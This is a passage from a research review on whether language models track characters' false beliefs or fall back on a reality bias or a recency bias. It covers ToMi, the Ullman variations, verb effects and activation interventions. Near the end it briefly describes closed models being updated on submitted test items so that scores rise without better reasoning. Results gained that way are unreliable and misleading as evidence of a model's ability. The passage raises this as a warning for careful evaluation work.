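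Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that the network was confusing two kinds of story. Both begin with the same five sentences, but the answer to "Where will Sally look for the milk?" depends on whether Sally comes back. They checked this on a simpler version of the test, where the network's median accuracy on the question was about 50%. When they changed the data so that both kinds of story had the same answer, the median rose to nearly 100%. The network had apparently failed to learn which kind of story called for which answer, and its errors had little to do with reality bias.

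### Removing the templates

Fixed templates can also make a model look better than it is. In the printed 2018 stories, Sally leaves the kitchen only when she will miss the move. A model could therefore spot the sentence about her leaving and answer "fridge" without working out what she saw.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) replaced the templates with a program that varies the sequence of events. Its simplest stories all contain a sentence in which Anne moves the object and one in which Sally leaves, in random order. Sally misses the move only if she leaves first, so the presence of either sentence doesn't reveal the story type. Longer stories shuffle the move among several entrances and exits. The program also adds up to two entrances or exits by a third character and up to two irrelevant remarks about what somebody likes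 or hates. It produces equal numbers of the three story types.

These changes make it harder to guess the story type, but they don't counterbalance the order of mention. The program always writes the move as "from" the old container "to" the new one, so the true location usually comes last. The irrelevant remarks can mention containers, which accidentally creates a few exceptions. If Anne moves the milk to the pantry and the next remark is that she hates the fridge, the fridge becomes the last place named. Scoring those stories separately would test the last-mention rule on data that many researchers have already used.

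### When control questions are easier, or harder

The resulting dataset, ToMi, was the basis for an early claim of recency bias in a large language model. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) tested GPT-3 on ToMi questions with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The largest version learned to name the object's last location almost always when asked where the object was, and almost never when asked where it had been. On belief questions, its answers shifted towards the last location when the prompt held more than two but fewer than eight examples, which the paper attributes to recency.

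GPT-3 did not apply a last-mention rule to every question, as its answers about where the object had been show. It could have used the rule only when unsure, which would explain the drift, but so would a reality bias. Its correct answers to the control questions may not show that it followed the story, because the answer to a memory question is always the first location and the answer to a reality question is always the second. Given worked examples, a model could learn to match the wording of the question to a position in the story.

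GPT-3.5, a later model, showed a similar gap between questions about facts and questions about beliefs in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). That paper also reports a joint score, which counts a story as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. For diagnosing reality bias, it would be more useful to count how often the model gets both locations right and then gives the true one as the character's belief.

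Part of the gap may arise because the belief question is harder. To say where Sean thinks the book is, a model has to work out where the book was when he left, while the usual memory question can be answered from the story's opening alone. "Where was the book when Sean went to the kitchen?" would be a closer match to the belief question. It has the same answer and requires the same timeline, but it doesn't ask what anyone thinks. A last-mention fallback would probably cause errors on both questions, whereas reality bias would affect only the one about Sean's belief.

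Control questions can also turn out harder than the questions they are supposed to support. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models a set of belief stories previously used with people:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | 77.2% | 98.3% |
| True-belief stories | 89.2% | 98.8% |
| Check questions | 29.6% | 67.3% |

People also did much worse on the check questions than on the belief questions, so a wrong answer to a check question doesn't show that a reader missed the facts needed to work out the belief. Discarding every story with a failed check would remove most of the models' answers, including many correct ones about beliefs.

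### What a speaker believed before

Control questions can also ask about an earlier belief. Nguyen and colleagues did this in their dialogues about people who change their minds, such as Alex, the restaurant customer. Llama 3 70B wrote both sides of each ten-turn conversation, following a scenario with at least one change of mind at turn 4 or later. The speaker marks the change with a phrase like "Actually" or "I just realized". A language model then filtered out unclear items, leaving 5,794 multiple-choice questions, including 340 about a speaker's state of mind before a change and 527 about a speaker's state of mind after one.

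With four options, guessing scores 25%. The six models did much better on the questions about the later state:

| Model | After the change | Before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 27.6% |
| Mistral Large | 65.7% | 40.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 15.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 27.7% |

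The average of 27.7%, which is close to chance, combines two different results. The two largest open models scored well above chance, while the two smallest scored so far below it that something must have drawn them to a wrong option. That option was probably the new belief, which is one of the choices in the published example, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the models chose. The models had mostly detected the changes, since they picked the right turn 67.5% of the time when asked when a change happened.

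Like the recency and interference that Nguyen and colleagues propose, a pull towards the truth could produce this gap, because the new belief is usually the correct one. The dataset offers a way to check, because its questions cover intentions, desires and emotions as well as beliefs and knowledge, and some of the scheduled changes are changes of goal. A new intention isn't true or false, so a pull towards the truth shouldn't make a model forget the old one, whereas recency should. The published scores don't separate the before-and-after questions by kind of mental state, but the data should allow it.

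That breakdown would still leave one alternative explanation to recency. A model might ignore the word "before" and report the speaker's present state of mind, whatever kind of state it is. The two explanations could be distinguished by having the other speaker bring up the old plan near the end, like the repeated booking policy suggested earlier.

Two papers also give reason to doubt that language models generally lose old information to new. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, showed models a long list that kept reassigning values to categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque", then asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per category, the 39 models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. Across all list lengths combined, every model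 did better on the first value. *Unable to Forget* (2025) likewise found that models asked for the latest value increasingly return outdated ones as the number of updates grows.

The dialogues contain only a few updates, so the three-value lists are the closest comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B recalled 59% of the first values without answer options, but got 12.1% on the four-option questions about earlier states of mind. A couple of updates are therefore not enough to erase an old value. But when models wrongly named another value from the same category, they tended to name one from late in the list, as a recency bias predicts.

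The form of the dialogues may matter more. A speaker has to signal the new belief, while the old one may only be implied by an assumption behind a question. A model could then have trouble with the old belief because the text never stated it clearly. Asking about the same belief in a copy of the conversation that stops just before the change would show how much of the difficulty was already there.

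### Facts before beliefs

Rivière and colleagues compared factual and belief questions on OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at many points during training. They took the 192 counterbalanced passages about Sean's book, David's wine and similar objects, and added four factual queries to each. Each query is an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". The correct completion is a place for two of the queries (the object's first or final location) and a person for the other two (whoever put the object in its first location or whoever moved it to the second).

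On these balanced passages, an order rule would score 50% on each query about a place. OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on both queries generally improved earlier in training than its accuracy on beliefs, and ended up higher. The model therefore wasn't answering factual questions by order alone.

Its belief answers over the same period suggest a pull towards the true location. On false-belief items that ended with a phrase like "David goes to get the wine from the", OLMo 2 13B averaged 29.5% over the first stage of training. By the bound derived earlier, 1 − 2A, at least 41% of its answers named the true location for reasons other than order or guessing. The destination rule could account for some of these. By the end of that stage, accuracy on these items had risen slightly above chance, and further training on instructions and preferences improved it again. (Items that used the verb "thinks" scored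 67.5% on average, so this pull depended heavily on wording.)

So OLMo 2 13B first learned where things were, then for a long time gave the true location as the place where the character would look, and only later began to separate the two. This only loosely resembles the account of three-year-olds who know where the chocolate is and point to it, because the model had by then been trained on about five trillion words and word fragments. The Pythia models, which were trained on 299 billion, scored around or below chance on questions about beliefs at every size.

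On the queries about people, OLMo 2 13B could identify who had moved the object but not who had put it in its first location, because it favored the mover in both cases. The order of the names doesn't explain this, since David is named both first and last in the printed wine passages, yet the model favored Marta. A model that always named the mover would score 100% on one of these queries and zero on the other, so a high score on the query about who moved the object is weak evidence on its own.

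### The character who always knows

Rivière and colleagues also changed the final sentence of each passage to ask about the character who moved the object, as in "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the right answer is always the fridge, whether or not David saw her. Regardless of what David saw, a model with reality bias would answer the fridge, and a model following the last-mention rule would answer whichever place was mentioned last.

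OLMo 2 13B's odds of choosing the garage, the wrong answer, were about 2.5 times as high when David had missed the move. The reported standard error gives a plausible range of about 1.8 to 3.6. (The paper prints the coefficient as −1.35 in base-2 logs, which matches its description of the effect if the log-odds compare the right location with the wrong one.) The word "thinks" had an even larger effect, and in passages containing it the model on average favored the garage even for Marta.

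The model may have mixed up the two people and partly answered for David. Or it may have learned to favor the start location whenever a story says somebody was away, no matter whom the question is about. Either would weaken the usual evidence of belief tracking, which is that a model's answers about David change with what David saw. A model that reacted to his absence without connecting it to him would show the same change.

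Asking about Marta alone doesn't settle the matter. Only OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 14M, which is about a thousandth the size, favored the start location when the query said that Marta "thinks". The other models may have got Marta right simply because they favored the true location. The difference between a model's log-odds for David and for Marta in the same false-belief passage is more informative. The two versions differ only in the name in the last sentence, so reality bias, the order rules and any general reaction to somebody's absence should cancel out, leaving the extent to which the model connects the missed move with David.

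## Verbs and familiar plots that imitate either bias

The verb "thinks" can make a model more likely to answer with the start location, as it did when Rivière and colleagues rewrote the last sentence of each passage to ask about the character who moved the object. A familiar plot can have a similar effect, because a model trained on many Sally-Anne stories may predict that every returning character will look in the old place. Either cue can hide a reality bias, and a different verb can make a model appear to have one.

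### Two endings for the same passage

Half of the 192 passages end with a phrase like "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the other half with one like "Sean goes to get the book from the". The right answer depends on what Sean saw, so the ending shouldn't matter.

The verb strongly affected GPT-3's answers. Trott and colleagues found that changing "thinks" to "goes to get" lowered the log-odds of the start location by 2.93 (standard error 0.388). That multiplies the odds of the true location by about 19, with a plausible range of 9 to 40. If a false-belief item had log-odds of 1.5 with "thinks", it would have about −1.4 with "goes to get", so the right answer would become a true-location error even though the events and their order were the same.

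What the character had seen also affected GPT-3's log-odds by 2.57 more with "goes to get". So the ending that led to more answers naming the true location also gave clearer evidence of belief tracking.

In the later study of 41 open models, Trott and colleagues counted each answer as either the start or the true location and estimated the verb effect for each model. The average coefficient was −1.6, meaning that "goes to get" cut the odds of a start-location answer to about a fifth. Individual models ranged from −11.67 to 1.5. An estimate as extreme as −11.67 usually means that a model gave nearly the same answer every time after one of the endings, so the median of −1.08 is probably a better summary. (GPT-3's −2.93 is on a different scale, because it measures a change in probabilities instead of a change in choices.)

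People show the effect too, with a coefficient of −1.02, near the middle of the models' range. However, they responded much more than any model to what the character had seen. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to text could be enough to produce the human verb effect, but not the full human sensitivity to what others know.

Among the 41 models, the verb effect grew by about two units with each tenfold increase in parameters, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at every size in their 17 models. The few extreme estimates may explain part of this disagreement.

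### Why "thinks" might hint at a mistake

Someone who knows that a shop is open would normally say "Tom knows the shop is open". "Tom thinks the shop is open" suggests that the speaker is unsure or knows that it's closed, a hint linguists call an anti-presupposition. If writers often use "thinks" for mistaken beliefs, a model could learn to expect something false after it. In the Sean story, the model could then answer "the box" even when Sean watched Anna move the book to the basket.

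Both research teams offer this explanation, and it fits the direction of the effect. But the passages have only two endings, so comparing them shows how much the results differ, not which ending biases the answer. "Goes to get the book from the" may favour the basket, because a person can only get a book from where it is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest testing other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". "Looks for the book in the" would also be useful because it doesn't imply that the search succeeds.

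### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

If "thinks" simply pushes answers towards the start location, it should help on false-belief items and hurt on true-belief ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this pattern. Changing "thinks" to "goes to get" lowered the log-odds of a right answer by 1.11, but an interaction of 2.07 reversed this effect on true-belief items. The reported pattern suggests that the regression uses false-belief items as its baseline. If so, the change in wording raised the log-odds on true-belief items by 0.96 (−1.11 + 2.07).

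The loss and the gain are nearly the same size, as they would be if "thinks" shifted models' answers in one direction by a fixed amount. The word therefore improves scores on false-belief questions without making models much better at working out what anyone believes.

OLMo 2's accuracies at the end of pretraining show how much this matters. The table converts them into the share of answers that named the true location. A model that always tracked beliefs would name the true location in 0% of answers when the character missed the move and 100% when the character saw it.

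| OLMo 2 size | "Goes to get", missed move | "Goes to get", saw move | "Thinks", missed move | "Thinks", saw move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 75% | 77% | 71% | 75% |
| 7B | 96% | 100% | 44% | 69% |
| 13B | 46% | 90% | 6% | 19% |
| 32B | 17% | 75% | 2% | 35% |

With "goes to get", the 7B model appears to show a clear reality bias. It got 2 of the 48 false-belief items right, so by the 1 − 2A bound, at least 92% of its answers named the true location for reasons other than guessing or order of mention. With "thinks" in the same stories, its accuracy was 56%, so the bound is below zero and sets no minimum for that share.

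The 13B model has the opposite problem, because its high false-belief score with "thinks" could be mistaken for proof that it had no reality bias and understood false beliefs well. It got 94% of false-belief items right, but it also named the start location 81% of the time when the character had watched the move. The same algebra, applied to true-belief items, implies that at least 62% of those answers named the start location for reasons other than guessing or order. "Goes to get" gives a lower false-belief score but shows more belief tracking, because the model's true-location answers rise by 44 points when the character sees the move, compared with 13 points for "thinks".

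A reality bias measured with one verb therefore applies only to that verb, which complicates comparisons between studies. The question in ToMi is where Sally "will look", while in StorySim it is where Bob "thinks" Anne is. Steele and colleagues' belief query also contains "thinks", which may partly explain why their models so rarely answered with the cup's true colour.

Apparent improvement with model size can mislead in the same way. From the smallest OLMo 2 model to the largest, accuracy on false-belief items with "thinks" rises from 29% to 98%, but accuracy on true-belief items with the same ending falls from 75% to 35%.

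### Training that changes the verb effect

The crossover appeared during OLMo 2's pretraining, before any instruction tuning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched its training data and found none of the 192 passages, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It could still have learned the general pattern from other stories about moved objects and from the ordinary use of "thinks".

Instruction training reduced the crossover across the 17 models by partly correcting poor performance on false-belief items that end with "goes to get". The estimated improvement was 0.37 log-odds, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.72, so it may be very small.

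Training models to reason at length made the crossover stronger. It lowered the log-odds of a correct answer on the same false-belief items by 1.09, which more than cancelled a general gain of 0.74. It also reduced accuracy on true-belief items. Only two model families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, had reasoning versions. The researchers scored next-word probabilities, so the models had no chance to reason before answering. The result is therefore weak evidence of how such models perform in normal use.

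Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on example answers and human preferences somewhat improved the smaller models' performance on false beliefs. It did little for true beliefs, and the 32B model got noticeably worse at them.

### Adding "thinks" from inside

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tried to produce the verb effect without changing the text. They took pairs of passages that differed only in their endings and recorded OLMo 2 7B Instruct's activations (the numbers its layers compute) at the last word. They subtracted the "goes to get" activations from the "thinks" ones and called the result a think vector. They then added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model read other passages. For each story, they built the vector from the other 11 stories, so it couldn't contain that story's answer.

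The method worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to passages ending in "goes to get" improved accuracy on false-belief items and reduced it on true-belief ones, just as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it had the reverse effect. Unexpectedly, adding the vector to false-belief items that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because applying the effect twice disrupted the model.

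This is good evidence that the model can shift between the two locations without any change to the story. It is weaker evidence about the word "thinks", because the endings also differ in "get" and in "from the" versus "in the". A vector built from "thinks the book is in the" and "knows the book is in the" would isolate the verb better.

### Eight altered stories

A familiar plot can push answers away from the true location even when the character can plainly see it. The evidence comes from a dispute about GPT-3.5. Psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 passed false belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) slightly changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the character no longer had the usual false belief.

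In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly said that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Ullman's changes had these results:

| Change | Actual contents or place | Candidate named last | GPT-3.5's answer |
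|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam can't read | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 98% |
| A friend she believes has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate, 87% |
| The containers are transparent, and a chest replaces the basket | box | box | chest, 94% |
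| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around | box | box | basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box | box | box | basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | box | basket, 99% |

Reality bias explains none of the errors, because it would have produced "popcorn" or "box" each time. That answer would also have been correct in every story except the one where Sam can neither read the label nor see inside, and so has no way of knowing what the bag contains. The first-mention rule would have given the same answers as reality bias, because all eight stories name the popcorn or the box first. The last-mention rule explains only the errors in the two stories that end with the chocolate label. Ullman found that having Sam read the label at the end had a strong effect on GPT-3.5's answers, but he gives no figures for different positions.

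The errors are consistent with a habit of completing the usual plot, in which the character is always wrong. On stories about moved objects, a model with this habit names the start location whether or not the character saw the move, so only true-belief items reveal the habit. The 1 − 2A bound still holds for such a model, because the habit only raises false-belief accuracy, which lowers the bound. The actual reality-bias share could be much higher than the bound.

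Ullman's evidence is limited because he used one story for each change, and small details could affect the answers. In an earlier version of the paper, an accidental double space flipped one of the answers about the transparent bag. Most of the altered cat stories also keep the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." A reader could take this as a hint that John is still mistaken, although GPT-3.5 also failed when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room.

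### Seeing without recognising

GPT-3.5 might also have missed a step in the altered stories, such as the inference that a person who looks at a clear bag knows what is in it. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by spelling out such steps one at a time. In a sample story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating. Fourteen stories, each run 20 times, gave 280 answers per wording:

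| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna reads the label | 22% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | – | 27% |

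Replacing "transparent" with "see-through", or adding that anyone can see inside, made no significant difference.

The correct answer here is what the container really holds, so a model that always followed reality bias would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 20% on the original wording, so reality bias could account for at most about 20% of its answers.

Two of the comparisons are relevant to recency. Anna's look at the container might help because it comes after the label, but moving it before the label lowered each model's score by only about four points. With 280 answers per wording, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Extra words between the label and the question might also weaken the label's influence. To test this, Pi and colleagues had Anna recognise "what it says" instead of "what is inside", and GPT-4 scored 27%. They conclude that distance explains only a small part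 of the rise to 90%. However, the control sentence also draws attention back to the label, which could offset some of the benefit of distance. The version in which Anna visualises the contents avoids this problem, and GPT-4 still scored 34 points lower on it than when she recognised them.

GPT-4 could usually give the right answer once the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues argue that this makes pure pattern matching unlikely, because their wordings are no closer to the standard story than Ullman's were. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise says the follow-up showed that spelling out these implications removes many of the errors. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that fails to infer that a character knows what she has looked at may still take its answer from the usual plot. Pi and colleagues also cite a study in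 which human participants did relatively badly on the transparent version.

### The classic story against random ones

Getachew and Saparov measured how much a familiar plot might help. They gave GPT-4 and R1 the classic story in which Sally puts a toy on a bed and Anne hides it under the bed. Both models scored 100%. On random StorySim stories that also had five events, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

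Familiarity probably explains some of this gap, but the random stories differ in other ways. They are about people moving between rooms instead of a hidden toy, and a model can answer wrongly because it lost track of who was where. The 100% score may also rest on very little evidence if the researchers used the same wording each time. Still, the comparison shows that a perfect score on the classic story doesn't guarantee good performance on an unfamiliar one, and therefore can't rule out reality bias.

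There is little evidence on whether the newest models still depend on the usual plot. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) rewrites Ullman's variations with new details, such as a see-through shoe box of toys labelled "nike shoes", and its title gives its conclusion. One of the rewritten stories is a poor test because the model has to say which way Jake will turn when he can't read a road sign, and nothing in the story determines the answer.

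Getachew and Saparov tested GPT-5.4 on random stories of 100 events. It did very well on questions about where people had gone, but scored poorly when asked where one character thinks another believes a third is. They didn't give it the classic story or break down its errors, so the low score could come from reality bias, a habit like naming the first shared room, or difficulty with the extra layer of belief.

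## Evidence from inside the model

So far, nearly all the evidence has come from changing a text and scoring the answers. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change a model's activations, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did when they added the "think" direction. If such a change makes a model report Anna's belief about the cup whether that belief came first or last in the text, the part the researchers changed must select the belief by something other than its position.

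### Copying part of one run into another

The main method is an interchange. With Anna's cup, it works like this:

1. Give the model "Anna believes the cup is blue" and ask what Anna thinks. It answers "blue".
2. Give it a matching text in which the colour is red, and record its activations.
3. Run the first text again, but replace a small part of the activations with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "red".

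If it does, the copied part carries the colour. Copying all the activations would prove little, because it would turn the first run into the second. Steele and colleagues therefore used a training procedure to find a small part that could change the answer, typically eight dimensions out of several thousand. They tested it on new items and compared it with randomly chosen parts.

### One store for beliefs and facts

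The researchers first looked for the part of the model that holds the colour. They trained it on questions about Anna's belief and tested it on questions about the cup's real colour. Swapping this part had 89% to 95% as much effect on answers about reality as on answers about belief. The average over both directions was slightly lower in OLMo-2-7B, at 87%. If the model kept beliefs and facts in separate places, the swap should have affected only the answers about belief. Swapping a random part had almost no effect. The result was similar at five different depths of Qwen2.5-7B, and in the 14-billion-parameter version when the items were about materials instead of colours.

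Steele and colleagues call this part a value slot. It also holds beliefs that the model has to infer, as in the painting items where Carol sees only one of the painters. In the base models, a part trained on stated beliefs also worked on inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of its usual effect.

The model uses the same store for both kinds of question, so the store can't explain why it answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. A simple classifier could identify from the activations at a colour word whether the word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. The model therefore has that information at the colour word, but the store isn't the part that uses it to choose between the colours.

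### A selector at the question

To find what determines the answer, the researchers used a second text about a different object in a different colour, such as one saying that someone believes a hat is green. They copied a small part of the activations from that text into the last word of a question about Anna's cup that the model would normally answer with the real colour, red. If the copied part carried a colour, the answer should become "green", but if it carried only the fact that the question was about a belief, the answer should become "blue", which is what Anna believes.

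The answer changed to the believed colour on all 90 test items in each of the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 models. Copying from a text about reality had the opposite effect every time.

This is strong evidence against selection by position, because the belief and reality sentences about the cup came in random order. If the copied part had encoded "take the last colour" or "take the first colour", it would have produced Anna's colour only about half the time.

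Steele and colleagues call these parts routers, one for belief and another for reality. The paper gives slightly different maximums in different places, but no router had more than 28% of the normal effect when used in place of the other. In Mistral and OLMo 2, the figure was close to zero; the researchers had set a limit of 30% before they tested those two models. In one Qwen model, a router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't just detect a single verb.

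### Removing the selector

An interchange can change an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. To rule this out, Steele and colleagues ran the models on ordinary items without copying anything in, and removed the selector instead. The table gives accuracy before and after:

| Model | Question | Selector intact | Selector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
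| OLMo-2-7B | Real colour | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Real colour | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Removing the wrong selector, or a random part of the same size, made little difference. The models therefore rely on these selectors in normal use.

After removal, accuracy fell almost to zero because the answers moved towards the competing colour. A model that had switched to the last-mention rule would still have been right about half the time. Without the belief selector, the models' answers about what Anna thought shifted towards the real colour, as in a reality bias. A weak belief selector could therefore be one cause of reality bias in an undamaged model. But the researchers created this failure themselves, so it shows only that such a cause is possible.

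### What this means for a recency-only account

Recency alone can't explain how these models answer these items. The models separate belief from reality using parts that work whichever is mentioned first, and without those parts they fail the items.

However, the base models' prompts included worked examples, and these had already corrected the models' recency errors. Steele and colleagues don't report what the selectors do without the examples, when the same models name the last colour. The selectors might be inactive, or they might be active but outweighed by a preference for recent text.

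A model can also have parts that help with beliefs and still do badly on a particular task. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in Pythia-2.8B, attention heads that help the model answer from a character's belief when it conflicts with general knowledge. Yet the same model's accuracy on the painting items halved when the painter Carol saw came first.

One check on the selectors also failed. Copying the belief signal into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers. Steele and colleagues think this happened because the text they copied from produced slightly unusual activations. The removal test doesn't have this problem because it doesn't copy anything in.

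### Finding the answer by order of mention

A model can also use position to answer correctly. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two people work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process seems to go as follows:

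1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", while Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".
2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", next to the beer's own mark.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model looks for the drink that carries the same pair of marks. This gives it the mark "first drink", but not yet the word.
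4. It uses that mark to retrieve the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. They tested the last two steps with a story whose right answer was "coffee", the second drink. They copied in activations from another story, whose right answer was "tea", the first drink. The model answered "tea" when the activations came from late in the network (after layer 56) and "beer" when they came from layers 34 to 52.

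"Beer" wasn't the right answer to either question, and the story about tea didn't mention it, so the copied activations must have carried the mark "first drink", which the model then applied to the story it was processing. This happened consistently across 80 pairs of stories, which is good evidence that the model finds the position of the answer before it retrieves the answer.

Some of the stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." A third lookback then brings information about Carla into the answer about Bob. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this information is Carla's order mark, but they can't confirm it using stories with only two characters.

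### Positional information and positional shortcuts

The marks record only order, but they don't make the model favour the first or last drink. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant numbers coats in order of arrival, then returns the one that matches the ticket, whether it came in first or last.

Reversing the two sentences about Bob and Carla shows the difference between this lookup and a last-mention rule:

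| | Bob's sentence first | Carla's sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on "beer" | first drink | second drink |
| Lookback answer about Bob's bottle | beer | beer |
| Last-mention answer about Bob's bottle | coffee | beer |

Changing the order of the text changes the mark in the lookback but not the answer, whereas it can change the answer the shortcut gives. The finding that models look up facts in a prompt by their order of mention is therefore weak evidence for a recency heuristic, because a model that tracks beliefs might also look them up this way.

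A lookup of this kind could still produce recency errors in a story about a moved object. Each container in the restaurant stories holds one drink, but Sean's book has been in both the box and the basket. If the model matched only the book and ignored who had put it where, it would find two places, and a preference for the later one would give "basket". The restaurant stories can't test this because nothing in them moves. A character who doesn't know what a container holds has no outdated belief about it, so the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a set of stories in which characters can hold false beliefs, but that result doesn't show how it fails.

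### How far the results reach

Steele and colleagues intervened on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a few templates about cups and colours. Prakash and colleagues tested models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but they also used only a few templates, and their prompts explained how characters form beliefs. They chose these models for their high accuracy on the task and kept only stories on which the models answered correctly. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 31% when the story said who could see whom. A model that fails the task might use the same process badly or use a different one.

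The cup items are also only about what Anna thinks, so they don't show whether the same selector would affect a prediction about where she will look. The selector might not, because *CARD* (2026) found that changing activations in models that process images improved their answers about belief and knowledge, but never about what a character intended to do.

### Interventions on wrong answers

To diagnose true-location errors, researchers would need to intervene while a model is making them. The closest study is *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). In its sample story, from BigToM, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't, and the model chooses between two statements of what she believes.

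Mistral-7B was usually wrong when Noor missed the swap. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to detect, from its activations, whether a statement was true and whether the character believed it. They then pushed the activations in the directions these classifiers had found:

| Change to the activations | Accuracy, true belief | Accuracy, false belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% |
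| Towards what the character believes | 96% | 30% |
| Away from what is true | 84% | 49% |
| Towards what the character believes but is false | 85% | 66% |

After the last change, Mistral's answers depended more on whether the character had seen the state change, so the effect was not just to make it give the true state less often. Before, it gave the true state about 28 percentage points more often when the character had seen the state change than when she hadn't. Afterwards, the difference was at least 51 points. DeepSeek-7B benefited less. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories in which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

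Pushing the activations away from the truth reduced the errors, which fits a reality bias. But the almond milk is both what the pitcher really contains and the last milk named, so the intervention has the same confound as the Sean story. A classifier trained on such stories could learn to detect the last-named option instead of the true one, and Zhu and colleagues report no control for order of mention.

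Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, avoided this confound by using prompts with only one claim, like the "I believe that p" statements described earlier. The right answer is always yes, but models often answered no when the claim was false. Reducing attention to the claim raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy when asked whether those claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so the change hadn't just made it say yes more often. This is evidence that a bias towards the truth caused some of Llama's errors. However, the method had little or no consistent effect in the other nine models, and the stories about moved objects may involve a different process.

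You et al. also examined nested questions that Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B had got wrong by giving the answer to a shorter chain of beliefs. They blocked each model's attention to one paragraph of the story at a time. Blocking the paragraph that supported the shorter chain had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's. The average drop in log-probability made the wrong answer about 300,000 times less likely in Gemma and about 70,000 times less likely in Qwen. Blocking the paragraph that supported the right answer made almost no difference.

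In the usual Sean story, this method would have the same weakness as cutting out Anna's move, because hiding that sentence should reduce errors under either explanation.

No published study appears to have intervened on a model while it wrongly gave a moved object's true location, with the order of mention counterbalanced. A study could copy a belief selector into a model that names the true location in both orders. If the model then named the original location in both orders, it must already have been tracking that location but failing to select it.

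## How to run the comparison and judge the result

Anyone who can send a model text can test it for reality bias and the last-mention rule, whereas changing its activations requires access to its parameters. The main difficulty is writing stories in which the two would lead to different answers, and writing enough of them to tell a real difference from chance.

### Building the stories

The stories should be new, because a model may have seen published ones in training. Hu and colleagues also describe "training away" in closed models, where a company can keep updating a model on the test items people send it, so the model improves on those items without reasoning any better. They recommend open models whose parameters stay fixed. That excludes the leading commercial systems, so a researcher testing those should hold back some stories for each new release.

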